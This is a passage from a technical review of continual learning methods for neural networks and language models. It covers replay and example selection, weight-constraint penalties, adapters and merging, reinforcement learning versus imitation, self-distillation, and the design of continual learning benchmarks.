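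Replay helped most when the new material was rare in the original training. When Kotha and Liang moved three quarters of the task data into the original training, replay no longer helped. On models with 8 billion weights, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The usual reason for keeping the replay share low is that old data leaves less training for the new task, but these results suggest that with small datasets, some replay often helps the model learn that task.

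### Which old examples to keep

If the memory is small, it may matter which examples it holds. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, divide forgetting into two parts. Selection error arises when the replayed examples don't represent the old data well. Integration error arises because training steps are noisy, so the weights wander and overwrite old knowledge even when the examples are good. Under assumptions about the shape of the loss near the current weights, they prove that average forgetting is at most

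$$A\,D(P, q) + B\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu N} + C\,\Delta.$$

Here $D(P,q)$ measures the mismatch between the old data $P$ and the replayed data $q$, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the training steps, $N$ is the number of steps, and $\Delta$ is the distance between the best weights for different tasks. The remaining letters are constants. Because the terms are added, better selection can't make up for noisy training, or vice versa.

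To reduce selection error, SuRe keeps the examples to which the model assigns the lowest average probability per token, and divides the memory equally among tasks. To reduce integration error, it trains one small set of add-on weights normally and maintains a second set as a running average of the first over roughly the last 200 steps. After training, the model uses only the averaged set.

On a sequence of 15 text tasks, surprise selection without weight averaging scored 72.1%, against 69.1% for reservoir sampling. Most of this gain probably comes from information about where one task ends and the next begins, which SuRe has and reservoir sampling lacks, rather than from surprise. In a further test, Hazard and colleagues gave random selection the same information and an equal share of the memory for each task. It scored 73.4%, against 74.2% for surprise selection. Averaging the weights added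 1.4 points to random selection and 1.9 to surprise selection.

Earlier researchers had found that choosing surprising examples worked worse than reservoir sampling, as Hazard and colleagues acknowledge. One likely reason is that surprising examples include mislabelled and meaningless ones, which no model can learn properly. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Coreset Selection via Reducible Loss in Continual Learning*, designed a method called CSReL to avoid this. It scores an example $i$ by its reducible loss,

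$$G_i = \ell_i(\theta_S) - \ell_i(\theta_D),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example, $\theta_S$ are the weights of a model trained only on the subset selected so far, and $\theta_D$ those of a model trained on the whole dataset. A mislabelled picture has a high loss under both models, so its score is low. A picture that repeats what the subset already teaches has a low loss under both, so its score is low too. High scores go to examples that a model can learn but hasn't yet learned from the subset. CSReL adds the few examples with the highest scores, retrains the model on the enlarged subset, and repeats this until the memory is full.

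Tong and colleagues tested CSReL on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with the 100 classes split into ten tasks and a memory of 200 pictures. Final accuracy was 13.8% with random selection and 12.2% when the memory kept the hardest pictures. CSReL reached 17.5%, or 18.5% when its scores also took earlier tasks into account. In a version for streams, where the method can't go back over the whole dataset, the gain over reservoir sampling was smaller, from 14.2% to 15.4%.

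### When to replay them

Other methods vary the timing of replay. Several use a finding by the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus that people forget fastest just after learning and more slowly later. Students who use flashcards apply this by reviewing a card after one day, then two, then four.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, give every old example a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and decays with each training step:

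$$m_{t+1} = m_t \exp\left(-\frac{a + \gamma\,\phi(\ell)}{S}\right).$$

Strength decays faster when the example's recent loss $\ell$ is high and slower when its stability $S$ is high. Here $\phi$ is an increasing function, and $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Each replay resets the strength to 1 and increases the stability. Weak examples are more likely to be replayed, the intervals between replays lengthen, and the share of old data shrinks as training goes on. The bookkeeping makes training about 5% slower.

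A schedule based on training steps has a weakness, because a step at a high learning rate moves the weights further than a step at a low one. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, therefore measure time by how far the weights have travelled:

$$\tau_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_{i-1} \rVert.$$

The distance the weights move in the first 24 steps of a task counts as one "day", and replay takes place on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on. This fits the previous section's account of forgetting, in which damage grows as the weights move. But distance is a rough measure because it counts every step's length regardless of direction, and movement in directions where the loss is flat does no harm.

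The table compares the four methods with plain replay of random old examples. The tests differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Test | Random replay | With the method | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuRe, without averaging (Hazard and colleagues) | 15 text tasks, equal memory per task | 73.4% | 74.2% | 76.3% |
| CSReL (Tong and colleagues) | 10 image tasks, 200 stored pictures | 13.8% | 17.5% | – |
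| MSSR (Lu and colleagues) | 3 text tasks, model with 7 billion weights | 52.8% | 54.5% | – |
| FOREVER (Feng and colleagues) | 15 text tasks, model with 0.6 billion weights | 64.5% | 69.4% | 77.8% |

FOREVER's gain of almost five points overstates the value of timing, because the method also penalises movement away from the weights at the end of the previous task. A better comparison is with VBM, an earlier method that also follows Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve but measures time in training steps. VBM scored 68.1% on the same test, only 1.3 points below FOREVER. MSSR improved on fixed replay by 1.4 to 1.7 points across three models. However, there was little forgetting to prevent in that test, since fixed replay was less than one point better than no replay.

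Networks also probably don't forget along Ebbinghaus's curve, which Lu and colleagues use only as a heuristic. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, recall of old facts collapsed and then partly returned without any replay, which a steadily decaying memory strength can't represent.

### Replay without the old data

Companies that release a model's weights often keep its training data private, so anyone else who wants to update the model has nothing to replay. One solution is to let the model write the replay data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before the update and sample text from it. They then train on

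$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of replay. The replay loss can take two forms. The simpler one is ordinary next-word training on the generated text. The other compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and penalises any difference, a measure known as the KL divergence. Both have the same effect on average when the text comes from the frozen model, but the second is less noisy because it uses all the probabilities instead of one sampled token.

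In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Ordinary training destroyed each earlier skill, while replaying generated problems preserved them all. Marek and colleagues then took a model with 205 million weights, trained on general educational text, and updated it on mathematics. With the KL penalty, generated text prevented forgetting about as well as the real training data.

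Chatbots pose an extra difficulty because their later training teaches them to answer users rather than write web pages. But when Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text marker, it produced passages resembling its original training data, such as the start of a medical article and some program code. Replaying this text made the Verilog update described in the previous section possible.

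Another option is to replay public data from another model's training. How well this works depends heavily on the loss. The public data worked as well as generated text with the KL penalty, but with next-word training it made Llama forget more than no replay at all, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection on top of Verilog. Kotha and Liang also used public substitutes successfully with their 8-billion-weight models, but they measured performance on the new task, not forgetting.

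Generated replay probably can't restore anything the model has already lost, and probably rarely includes facts the model rarely writes about. No replay method helps a model that has run out of capacity, as results from the heavily trained English and Spanish model showed.

### Is memory the real constraint?

Much of the research on selection assumes a memory of a few hundred examples. Abbes and colleagues argue that this limit is wrong for language models, because disk space is plentiful while computing power is scarce. They keep all the old data on disk and load it in the background during training. The storage prices in the opening section support their argument.

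Replay uses computing that could otherwise go to training a larger model, so the two should be compared. Abbes and colleagues trained models with 99 million to 6 billion weights on up to five languages in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Replaying 25% old data improved results more than spending the same computing on a larger model, but raising the share to 50% improved them less than a larger model would have. They also made replay more effective with almost no extra computing. After every 500 batches, they moved the weights nine tenths of the way back to where they were before those batches. In theory, this favours weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions, so that learning from one batch helps with the others.

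In the experiments with SuRe, using more computing for replay raised accuracy far more than enlarging the memory or selecting its contents. With random selection and equal memory for each task, enlarging the memory from 150 to 1,500 examples raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Replaying one old example for every two new ones, instead of one for every 16, raised it by 6.7 points. Choosing surprising examples added between 0.7 and 1.7 points, depending on the amount of replay.

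Selecting examples carefully also takes extra computation. SuRe needs an extra pass over each new dataset, and CSReL took about 18 minutes to select pictures from CIFAR-10, including the time to train its reference model. Ibrahim and colleagues replayed the old data in its original order, with no selection, and still came within 0.02 of joint retraining.

Storage limits or the law can force an organisation to keep only a small memory of old data, which can severely limit accuracy. On CIFAR-100, increasing the memory from 200 pictures to 500 with reservoir sampling raised accuracy from 14.2% to 21.1%, far more than CSReL gained by choosing the 200 more carefully. For an organisation that has its old data, a modest share of random replay is the sensible default.

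*When to Review* (2026) provides the best evidence against this default. Its method, Spaced Repetition Training, applies a flashcard schedule to continual pre-training, bringing an old example back sooner if the model now predicts it badly. In tests on Wikipedia and programming questions, the method recovered old knowledge that training without replay lost. With the larger of the two models tested, it also preserved general abilities that uniform replay damaged. If these results hold for the much larger updates that Ibrahim and colleagues studied, the timing of replay deserves more attention in such updates than the amount of old data stored.

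### Outdated examples

Replay reinforces whatever is in the memory, including facts that have changed. If the old articles name a former prime minister as the current one, replaying them works against the update. Methods that favour poorly remembered examples could make this worse. Once the model has learned the new name, it predicts the old articles badly, so MSSR and Spaced Repetition Training would tend to replay them more often. The scores these methods use can't distinguish forgotten facts from correctly replaced ones, so developers would have to find the outdated examples themselves and remove them or mark them with a date.

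Replay involves choosing which old data to keep, while the new data is fixed. Ibrahim and colleagues could find the best share of English to mix into 200 billion tokens of German, but varying that share could not show whether a different German collection would have taught the model more. The reducible loss used in CSReL comes from work on new data. Mindermann and colleagues used it in 2022 to choose which examples to train on next, but their method could only score examples they already had.

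## Limiting how far an update moves the model

Replay counters forgetting by adding old data. Other methods train on the new data alone and limit how much the model's weights or outputs can change.

### Holding important weights in place

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2.$$

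Here $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$ on the old data, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for weights with higher Fisher information. After calculating the $F_i$, a developer no longer needs the old data.

In the two-weight example, which starts from (1, 0), only the first weight affects the old prediction, so $F_1 = 1$ and $F_2 = 0$. With the new example, $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 0$, the loss becomes

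$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2.$$

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), the weights that fit both examples. The first training step still lowers both weights equally, because the spring hasn't stretched yet. The spring then pulls the first weight back to 1, while the second weight falls to −1. Equal springs on both weights would not lead to this solution. With $\lambda = 1$, training would stop at (2/3, −1/3), where the old prediction has fallen from 1 to 2/3 and the new one is still 1/3 too high.

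The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights it would have $10^{18}$ entries, so elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal, the $F_i$. This loses any information about weights that can compensate for each other. Suppose the old example had been $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 1$, with old weights (0.5, 0.5), and the new one is $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 0$. The weights (0, 1) fit both examples. The full matrix would allow the model to reach them, because lowering one weight and raising the other by the same amount leaves the old prediction unchanged. But the diagonal entries are both 1, so a penalty that uses only the diagonal resists movement in either weight. With $\lambda = 1$, training stops at (0.25, 0.5), where each prediction is wrong by 0.25.

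The problem gets worse over a long series of tasks, because each task adds its own penalties. With the full Fisher matrix, an example that involves every weight restricts movement in only one direction, but the diagonal version penalizes changes to every weight. The method can therefore leave no weights free to move long before the network reaches its capacity. The Fisher information also describes the curvature only near the weights where it was measured, so the penalties from early tasks become less accurate as later tasks move the weights.

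Newer methods are designed to better measure how important each weight is to old tasks. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, trace each predicted word back through the network and divide the credit for it among the weights. Weights with more credit on old tasks then receive smaller updates. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the most important weights for summarising and for completing code overlapped little when separate copies learned the two tasks. They overlapped much more when one copy learned both in turn, which suggests that the second task altered weights the first one needed. Part of the increase may come from comparing weights within one model instead of between two.

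### Adapters, selected weights and merging

A low-rank adapter freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the updated matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

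Removing an adapter restores the old model exactly. A developer can keep one adapter per task without losing performance on earlier tasks, but someone has to know which adapter each question needs, as in task-incremental learning. An adapter that is always switched on can still change answers to old questions.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, measured how much adapters reduce new learning. They trained four language models on 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world, then asked multiple-choice questions about those changes. The table compares adapters with ordinary fine-tuning of all weights. Scores for old skills are averaged over tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming, and changes in scores are in percentage points.

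| Model | New facts, all weights | New facts, adapter | Old skills, all weights | Old skills, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +25.4 | +20.1 | −16.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.0 | +10.9 | −10.6 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +18.2 | +18.6 | −12.2 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +19.1 | +13.6 | −9.2 | +2.0 |

The adapters prevented most of the loss, but in three of the four models they also reduced the gain on new facts by 4 to 6 points. These models had acquired the old skills in the table late in training, when their developers turned them into assistants. In general, the more this stage had improved a skill, the more ordinary fine-tuning damaged it.

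Lowering the learning rate may provide much of the benefit of an adapter. The table compares both methods at the same rate, but Padmanabhan and colleagues also trained all the weights at other rates and selected the run that learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on any of the three old skills. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, this run beat the adapter on the new facts and on every old skill. The comparison somewhat favors training all the weights, because the adapter might also have done better at another rate.

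In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights at different learning rates on 1,024 examples of judging the stance of Chinese texts. At a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, the model gained 12 points on the new task and kept 97% of its previously correct answers on four other tests. At $10^{-5}$, it kept only 33% of those answers and its score on the new task fell by 2 points. These results are averages of two runs per rate.

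Another option is to update only a few selected weights and leave the rest unchanged. The result depends heavily on which weights are selected. In the two-weight model, training only the second weight leads straight to (1, −1). Training only the first leads to (0, 0) and lowers the old prediction from 1 to 0, which is worse than training both. Choosing the right weights in a large network requires importance scores, which have the same weaknesses as in elastic weight consolidation.

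Merging starts from a finished update and moves the weights part of the way back:

$$W = W_{\text{old}} + s\,(W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}}), \qquad 0 < s < 1.$$

Interpolating between the old and new weights after training limits the update without freezing any weights during training. If both losses are roughly quadratic, moving only half the distance does a quarter of the damage to the old task and keeps three quarters of the improvement on the new one. In the two-weight example, the midpoint between the old weights (1, 0) and the new weights (0.5, −0.5) is (0.75, −0.25). The old loss there is 0.031 instead of 0.125, and the new loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.125.

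Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tried this on a model they had trained on mathematics. The training had raised its score on competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4%, but lowered its scores on logic puzzles from 81.6% to 74.5% and on graduate-level science questions from 62.9% to 58.7%. They moved the weights halfway back to their values before this training and kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix. The merged model scored 50.2% on mathematics, 79.4% on logic and 61.6% on science, so it retained 74% of the gain and recovered 69% of each loss. Merging without selecting directions recovered more of the science score but less of the logic score.

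### From weights to outputs

Users care about a model's answers, and the distance its weights have moved is only an indirect measure of how much those answers have changed. KL divergence measures the change in outputs. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over possible answers, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and large when $Q$ gives a low probability to answers that are likely under $P$. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters. For small changes $\Delta$ in the weights, the divergence between the old and the new predictions is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where $F$ is the full Fisher matrix. Elastic weight consolidation therefore approximately limits how much the model's outputs change on old data.

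Many tasks have several correct solutions at different distances from the old model. Suppose a model names a digit to indicate whether the digit in a picture is even or odd, and any even digit is a correct answer when the pictured digit is even. For one picture of an even digit, the old model gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 10% and "3" 30%. The table lists three ways to reach perfect accuracy and the divergence of each from the old predictions, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old})$, using natural logarithms.

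| New prediction | Divergence from the old model |
|---|---|
| Always "8" | 2.30 |
| Always "4" | 0.51 |
| "4" with probability 6/7, "8" with probability 1/7 | 0.36 |

The third solution removes the wrong answer and keeps the right answers in their old proportions. No fully correct solution is closer to the old model.

When a model learns by imitating outside text, the text determines which solution it learns. If the person who labelled the picture wrote "8", the model moves the full 2.30. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, called on-policy data, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives, so the model tends to end near its old preferences.

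The gradients point to a further reason. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$. Averaged over the model's own answers, the gradient that makes each answer more likely is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Once all the model's answers are correct, they earn the same reward, and the updates cancel out on average. Training on a fixed set of answers from another source, by contrast, keeps changing the model until it reproduces their wording.

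### The experiments behind RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation on four tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing software tools, and they trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for changing the model. They measured forgetting in the language model with six general tests, including tests of common sense, knowledge and programming, and in the robot model by testing how well it opened and closed drawers.

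One study trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning and imitation at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged. Imitation lowered them, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss in old abilities.

To find out why, they took a small network that had learned both digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. They then compared predictors of how much it forgot about clothing. The best was $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$ measured on the digits, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse order explained 93%, and the distance the weights moved, weighted by Fisher information, explained 58%. In the language models, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old} \,\|\, \text{new})$ explained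 71%. A developer can measure this divergence during an update without any old data.

Two further tests suggest that the answers a model learns from affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the correct digit labels closest to its old predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, a model trained with a version of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but doesn't penalise wrong ones forgot roughly as little as one trained with the standard version. A model trained on outside examples of both right and wrong answers forgot roughly as much as one trained by imitation.

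They also ruled out the explanation that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. Other researchers had observed such sparse updates, but these came from rounding in a 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed the same.

### How well the finding holds up

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. When Llama 3.1 8B imitated a larger model's solutions to an arithmetic puzzle, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost 36.4 on other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the usual KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

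The data also has to stay up to date. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own correct answers, all sampled before training began, it still forgot a lot. This fits the gradient argument, because those answers stop matching the model's own as soon as it changes. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and it takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

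The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence that KL divergence explains why. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold in their experiments. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the link on two models and two collections of documents and found correlations between −0.55 and +0.54, although each correlation is based on only six trained models. They also added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty reduced the average loss of old skills from 12.2 to 1.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B, but the model also learned fewer new facts. In Llama, the penalty didn't reduce the loss.

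Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked models' performance on the problems they were training on. In mathematics, the models kept learning to solve new problems but increasingly lost the ability to solve others, and the share they could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell. The general tests used in the 2025 experiments would miss such losses.

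A greater limitation is that reinforcement learning needs correct answers to reinforce. GRPO, the standard method in these experiments, samples a group of answers and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 8 attempts 92% of the time ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$). When asked about facts from after its training cutoff, a model may never give the right answer. News articles also don't come with a program for checking answers.

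### Self-distillation

Self-distillation tries to get the benefits of on-policy data without a reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student receives only a question. The teacher receives the question together with a demonstration, such as an expert's answer. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
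2. The teacher processes the same answer word by word. At each position, it gives probabilities for the next word, taking the demonstration into account.
3. A KL divergence compares the student's and the teacher's probabilities at every position.
4. Gradient descent changes the student to reduce the divergence, while the teacher stays fixed.
5. The teacher's weights then move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's.

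The student learns what it would have written at each point if it had seen the demonstration, rather than copying the demonstration itself. This works because language models can use an example in their prompt without any training. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right software tool in 42% of cases without a demonstration and in 100% with one. The teacher, which is the same model with the demonstration in its prompt, also stayed closer to the original model than imitation would have, with a divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

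The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on three new tasks. Its average on the tests of old skills was 65.5% before training.

| New task | Before training | Imitation | Self-distillation | Old skills after imitation | Old skills after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

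When one model learned all three tasks in turn, self-distillation also preserved its performance on the earlier ones. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took about four times as long.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its training cutoff. After training on the articles as plain text, the method used in continual pre-training, the model answered 9% of questions fully correctly. It answered 80% fully correctly after learning to imitate questions and answers that another model had written about the articles, and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 7%, 80% and 98%.

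### Where self-distillation fails

The method depends on a teacher that can make use of the demonstration. On the chemistry task, self-distillation did worse than imitation for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it was used to answering directly. The student's own answers were too far from the desired behaviour for the teacher to correct them word by word.

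Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, build a similar requirement into a mathematical model of reasoning as a path through a network of steps. They prove that self-distillation can learn new tasks without forgetting, because its hints change only the few decisive steps. Imitation changes every step and can overwrite old knowledge. But the proof assumes that the model already gives each needed step a small probability above zero.

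Wang and colleagues found a large failure in SDPO, a closely related method whose teacher sees a correct solution or feedback on the student's attempt. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With a fixed teacher, the score in competition mathematics rose from 32.7% to 56.4%, then fell to 34.4% by the end of the sequence. Tool use ended at 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. With a teacher that moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third task and its scores stayed near zero. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the starting model in every category.

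The comparison isn't quite fair, because SDPO used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and a high rate alone can cause forgetting. But the rate is probably not the whole explanation, because self-distillation did not collapse at rates in the same range in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues offer another reason, which is that the teacher can pull the student towards someone else's solution even though the student trains on its own answers. In the digit example, a teacher shown the solution "8" will favour "8", although "4" is equally correct and more familiar to the student. They prove that the extra distance this adds equals the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the predictions closest to the student's that have the same success rate as the teacher's, which is 2.30 − 0.36 = 1.94 in the example.

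Training on a single subject hurt performance most on tests moderately similar to that subject. Performance mostly improved on very similar and very different tests. Evron and colleagues proved a comparable pattern for linear models.

The opposite arrangement uses outside text but takes the learning target from the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues split each news passage into an opening and a following sentence. A frozen copy of the model predicts the sentence when given the opening, and the model is trained to match those predictions without the opening. The model being trained generates no text. Among training runs that lost no more than about 5 points on each old skill, this method scored 44.2% on the new facts with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. With Llama, the scores were 44.9% and 33.9%. On-policy text is therefore neither sufficient nor strictly necessary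 for low forgetting, and the training target also matters.

### Why the choice of data affects forgetting

These results show that the choice of training data affects how much a model forgets. In the digit experiment, two entirely correct sets of labels for the same pictures led to different amounts of forgetting. A developer who compares datasets only by what a model learns from them would miss this difference.

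The style of an answer can matter as much as its content. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical answers that included no reasoning. Training the model to imitate these answers shortened its responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation from the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Converting outside data into the model's own style once, before training, may not be enough. *iSDFT* (2026) describes a 2024 method in which the model first rewrites the training answers in its own words. Padmanabhan and colleagues adapted this method to their news passages. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following score fell from 85.5% to 49.9% after training on the rewritten passages, but only to 75.5% after training on the originals. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) proposes using sampling instead to bring outside answers closer to what the model would produce.

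Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's own data is safer to learn from than internet text or the experience of other systems. Taken alone, this advice would favour data close to what the model already produces, from which it often has the least to learn. The invented news passages caused more forgetting than a collection of biomedical documents, but the models also had more to learn from the news passages.

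For the virtual assistant described by Jiang and colleagues, the developer could record people buying things at a new shop, or let the assistant try to buy things there and check whether it ordered the right item. Training the assistant on its own successful attempts would probably damage its other skills less than training it on the recordings. But if it never completes a purchase, it has no successful attempts to train on and needs the human recordings, perhaps as demonstrations for a teacher. The developer has to choose before collecting the data, because recordings of human shoppers don't contain the assistant's mistakes.

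## What continual learning tests measure and what they fix in advance

Researchers test most continual learning methods on data that the test designers have already chosen. This makes the methods easy to compare, but we can learn little from the scores about whether a learner could have found better data for itself.

### How a standard test is built

Designers usually take a well-known dataset and cut it into pieces. For Split CIFAR-100 they use CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs of 100 kinds of thing, including apples, bicycles and wolves. The test goes as follows:

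1. The designer divides the 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes each and puts the tasks in order.
2. The learner trains on the first task's 5,000 training pictures, all correctly labelled.
3. The designer takes these pictures away, except for any that the rules allow the learner to keep, and hands over the pictures for the next task.
4. After the tenth task, the learner classifies test pictures from all ten. Its average accuracy is the score.

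CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists 91.5% as the best score. CSReL, the selection method by Tong and colleagues, reached 17.5% on ten tasks from the same collection. Much of this gap probably comes from training before the first task. The leading method uses a large network of a type that researchers usually train first on millions of other photographs, whereas a network with random starting weights has to learn everything from the test's pictures.

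The test's designer chooses the pictures, their labels, the order in which they arrive and the timing of each update. The learner controls only how its weights change and, if the rules allow a memory, which old pictures it keeps. Choosing better data can therefore raise the score somewhat, as it did for CSReL, but only by selecting among pictures the learner has already received, so a learner that confuses wolves with foxes has no way to get more pictures of foxes.

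### The order of the tasks

The order of the examples alone can change the result. When the two-weight model learned $x = (1, 0)$, $y = 1$ first and $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 0$ second, its prediction for the first example ended up wrong by 0.5. In the opposite order, starting from weights (0, 0), the model already fits $x = (1, 1)$, $y = 0$, so learning that example changes nothing. Learning the other example then moves the weights to (1, 0), where the prediction for $x = (1, 1)$ is wrong by 1. The squared error is four times as large as in the original order.

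There are more than $10^{92}$ ways to divide 100 classes into ten ordered tasks of ten, and an experiment can try only a few. Mundt and colleagues complained that researchers routinely overlook the effects of task order and of overlap between tasks for the sake of comparability. They also reported better results when they chose the order.

Chen et al. (2025), in *CLDyB*, searched for task sequences on which existing methods do badly. They found some that were hard for several leading methods and others that exposed the weaknesses of a single method. If a search can find sequences that lower scores, a learner that picked its own next task could perhaps find some that raise them.

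Order also matters in industrial inspection, where a model looks for defects in pictures of manufactured parts. *InCLAD* (2026) compares many task orders and finds that performance depends on both the structure of the sequence and the type of detector. A factory has little control over the order in which it introduces products, so it needs a method that works even when the order is bad. InCLAD only approximates a factory, because it presents components from public datasets one after another and leaves out changes over the years in cameras, quality standards and how inspectors label defects.

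Mundt and colleagues also object that most tests assume a closed world, in which a model sees only the kinds of data it trained on. Halfway through Split CIFAR-100, the learner hasn't seen 50 of the classes, but the test includes no pictures from those classes until it has trained on them, so the learner never has to recognise that something is unfamiliar. Outside the test, neural networks often give confident but meaningless answers to unfamiliar inputs. A learner that can't recognise what it doesn't know has no good basis for choosing which new examples to request.

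### What researchers choose to limit

Verwimp and colleagues surveyed the constraints that researchers impose. They collected papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023 whose titles contained "continual", "incremental", "lifelong", "forgetting" or "catastrophic", and examined 77 of them. All but three limited the number of old examples a method could store, and in most of the 77 the methods stored no raw examples. More than half did not mention how much computation their methods needed. Papers that compared computation often put the comparison in an appendix.

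A company with its own servers has nearly the opposite priorities, because computing costs it far more than storage. In one of the three exceptions, Prabhu and colleagues kept all the data and limited computing instead. The other two were about reinforcement learning and about searching a growing collection of documents.

Two of the four conferences in the survey are devoted to computer vision, so it is weaker evidence about work on language. The survey also recorded how papers treat memory and computing, but not how many let the learner choose its data.

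### Updating on successive web crawls

*TiC-LM* (2025) tests a situation much closer to how language models go out of date. It uses 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between May 2013 and July 2024, and is orders of magnitude larger than earlier tests of the same kind. The designers filtered each snapshot without using information from later ones, so information from 2020 doesn't affect the data a model trains on for 2016. The model trains on the snapshots in order. The designers then measure how well it predicts held-out web pages from different periods, as well as dated material from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and software documentation.

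An earlier version of *TiC-LM* found that some public models trained on data from before 2023 had up to 45% higher perplexity on nouns in Wikipedia articles from 2024 than on nouns in older articles.

The best continual recipe reached a loss on held-out web pages similar to that of the main baseline, retraining from scratch, with 2.6 times less computing. It mixed a fixed share of old data into each update, which is called replay, and raised and lowered the learning rate for every snapshot, with the peak falling over time. Ibrahim and colleagues had shown that replay and a renewed learning rate work for a single large update, and TiC-LM shows that they also work for more than a hundred updates in a row. Replay was crucial for general web pages but less so for the specialised material, so the best share of old data depends on how the model will be used.

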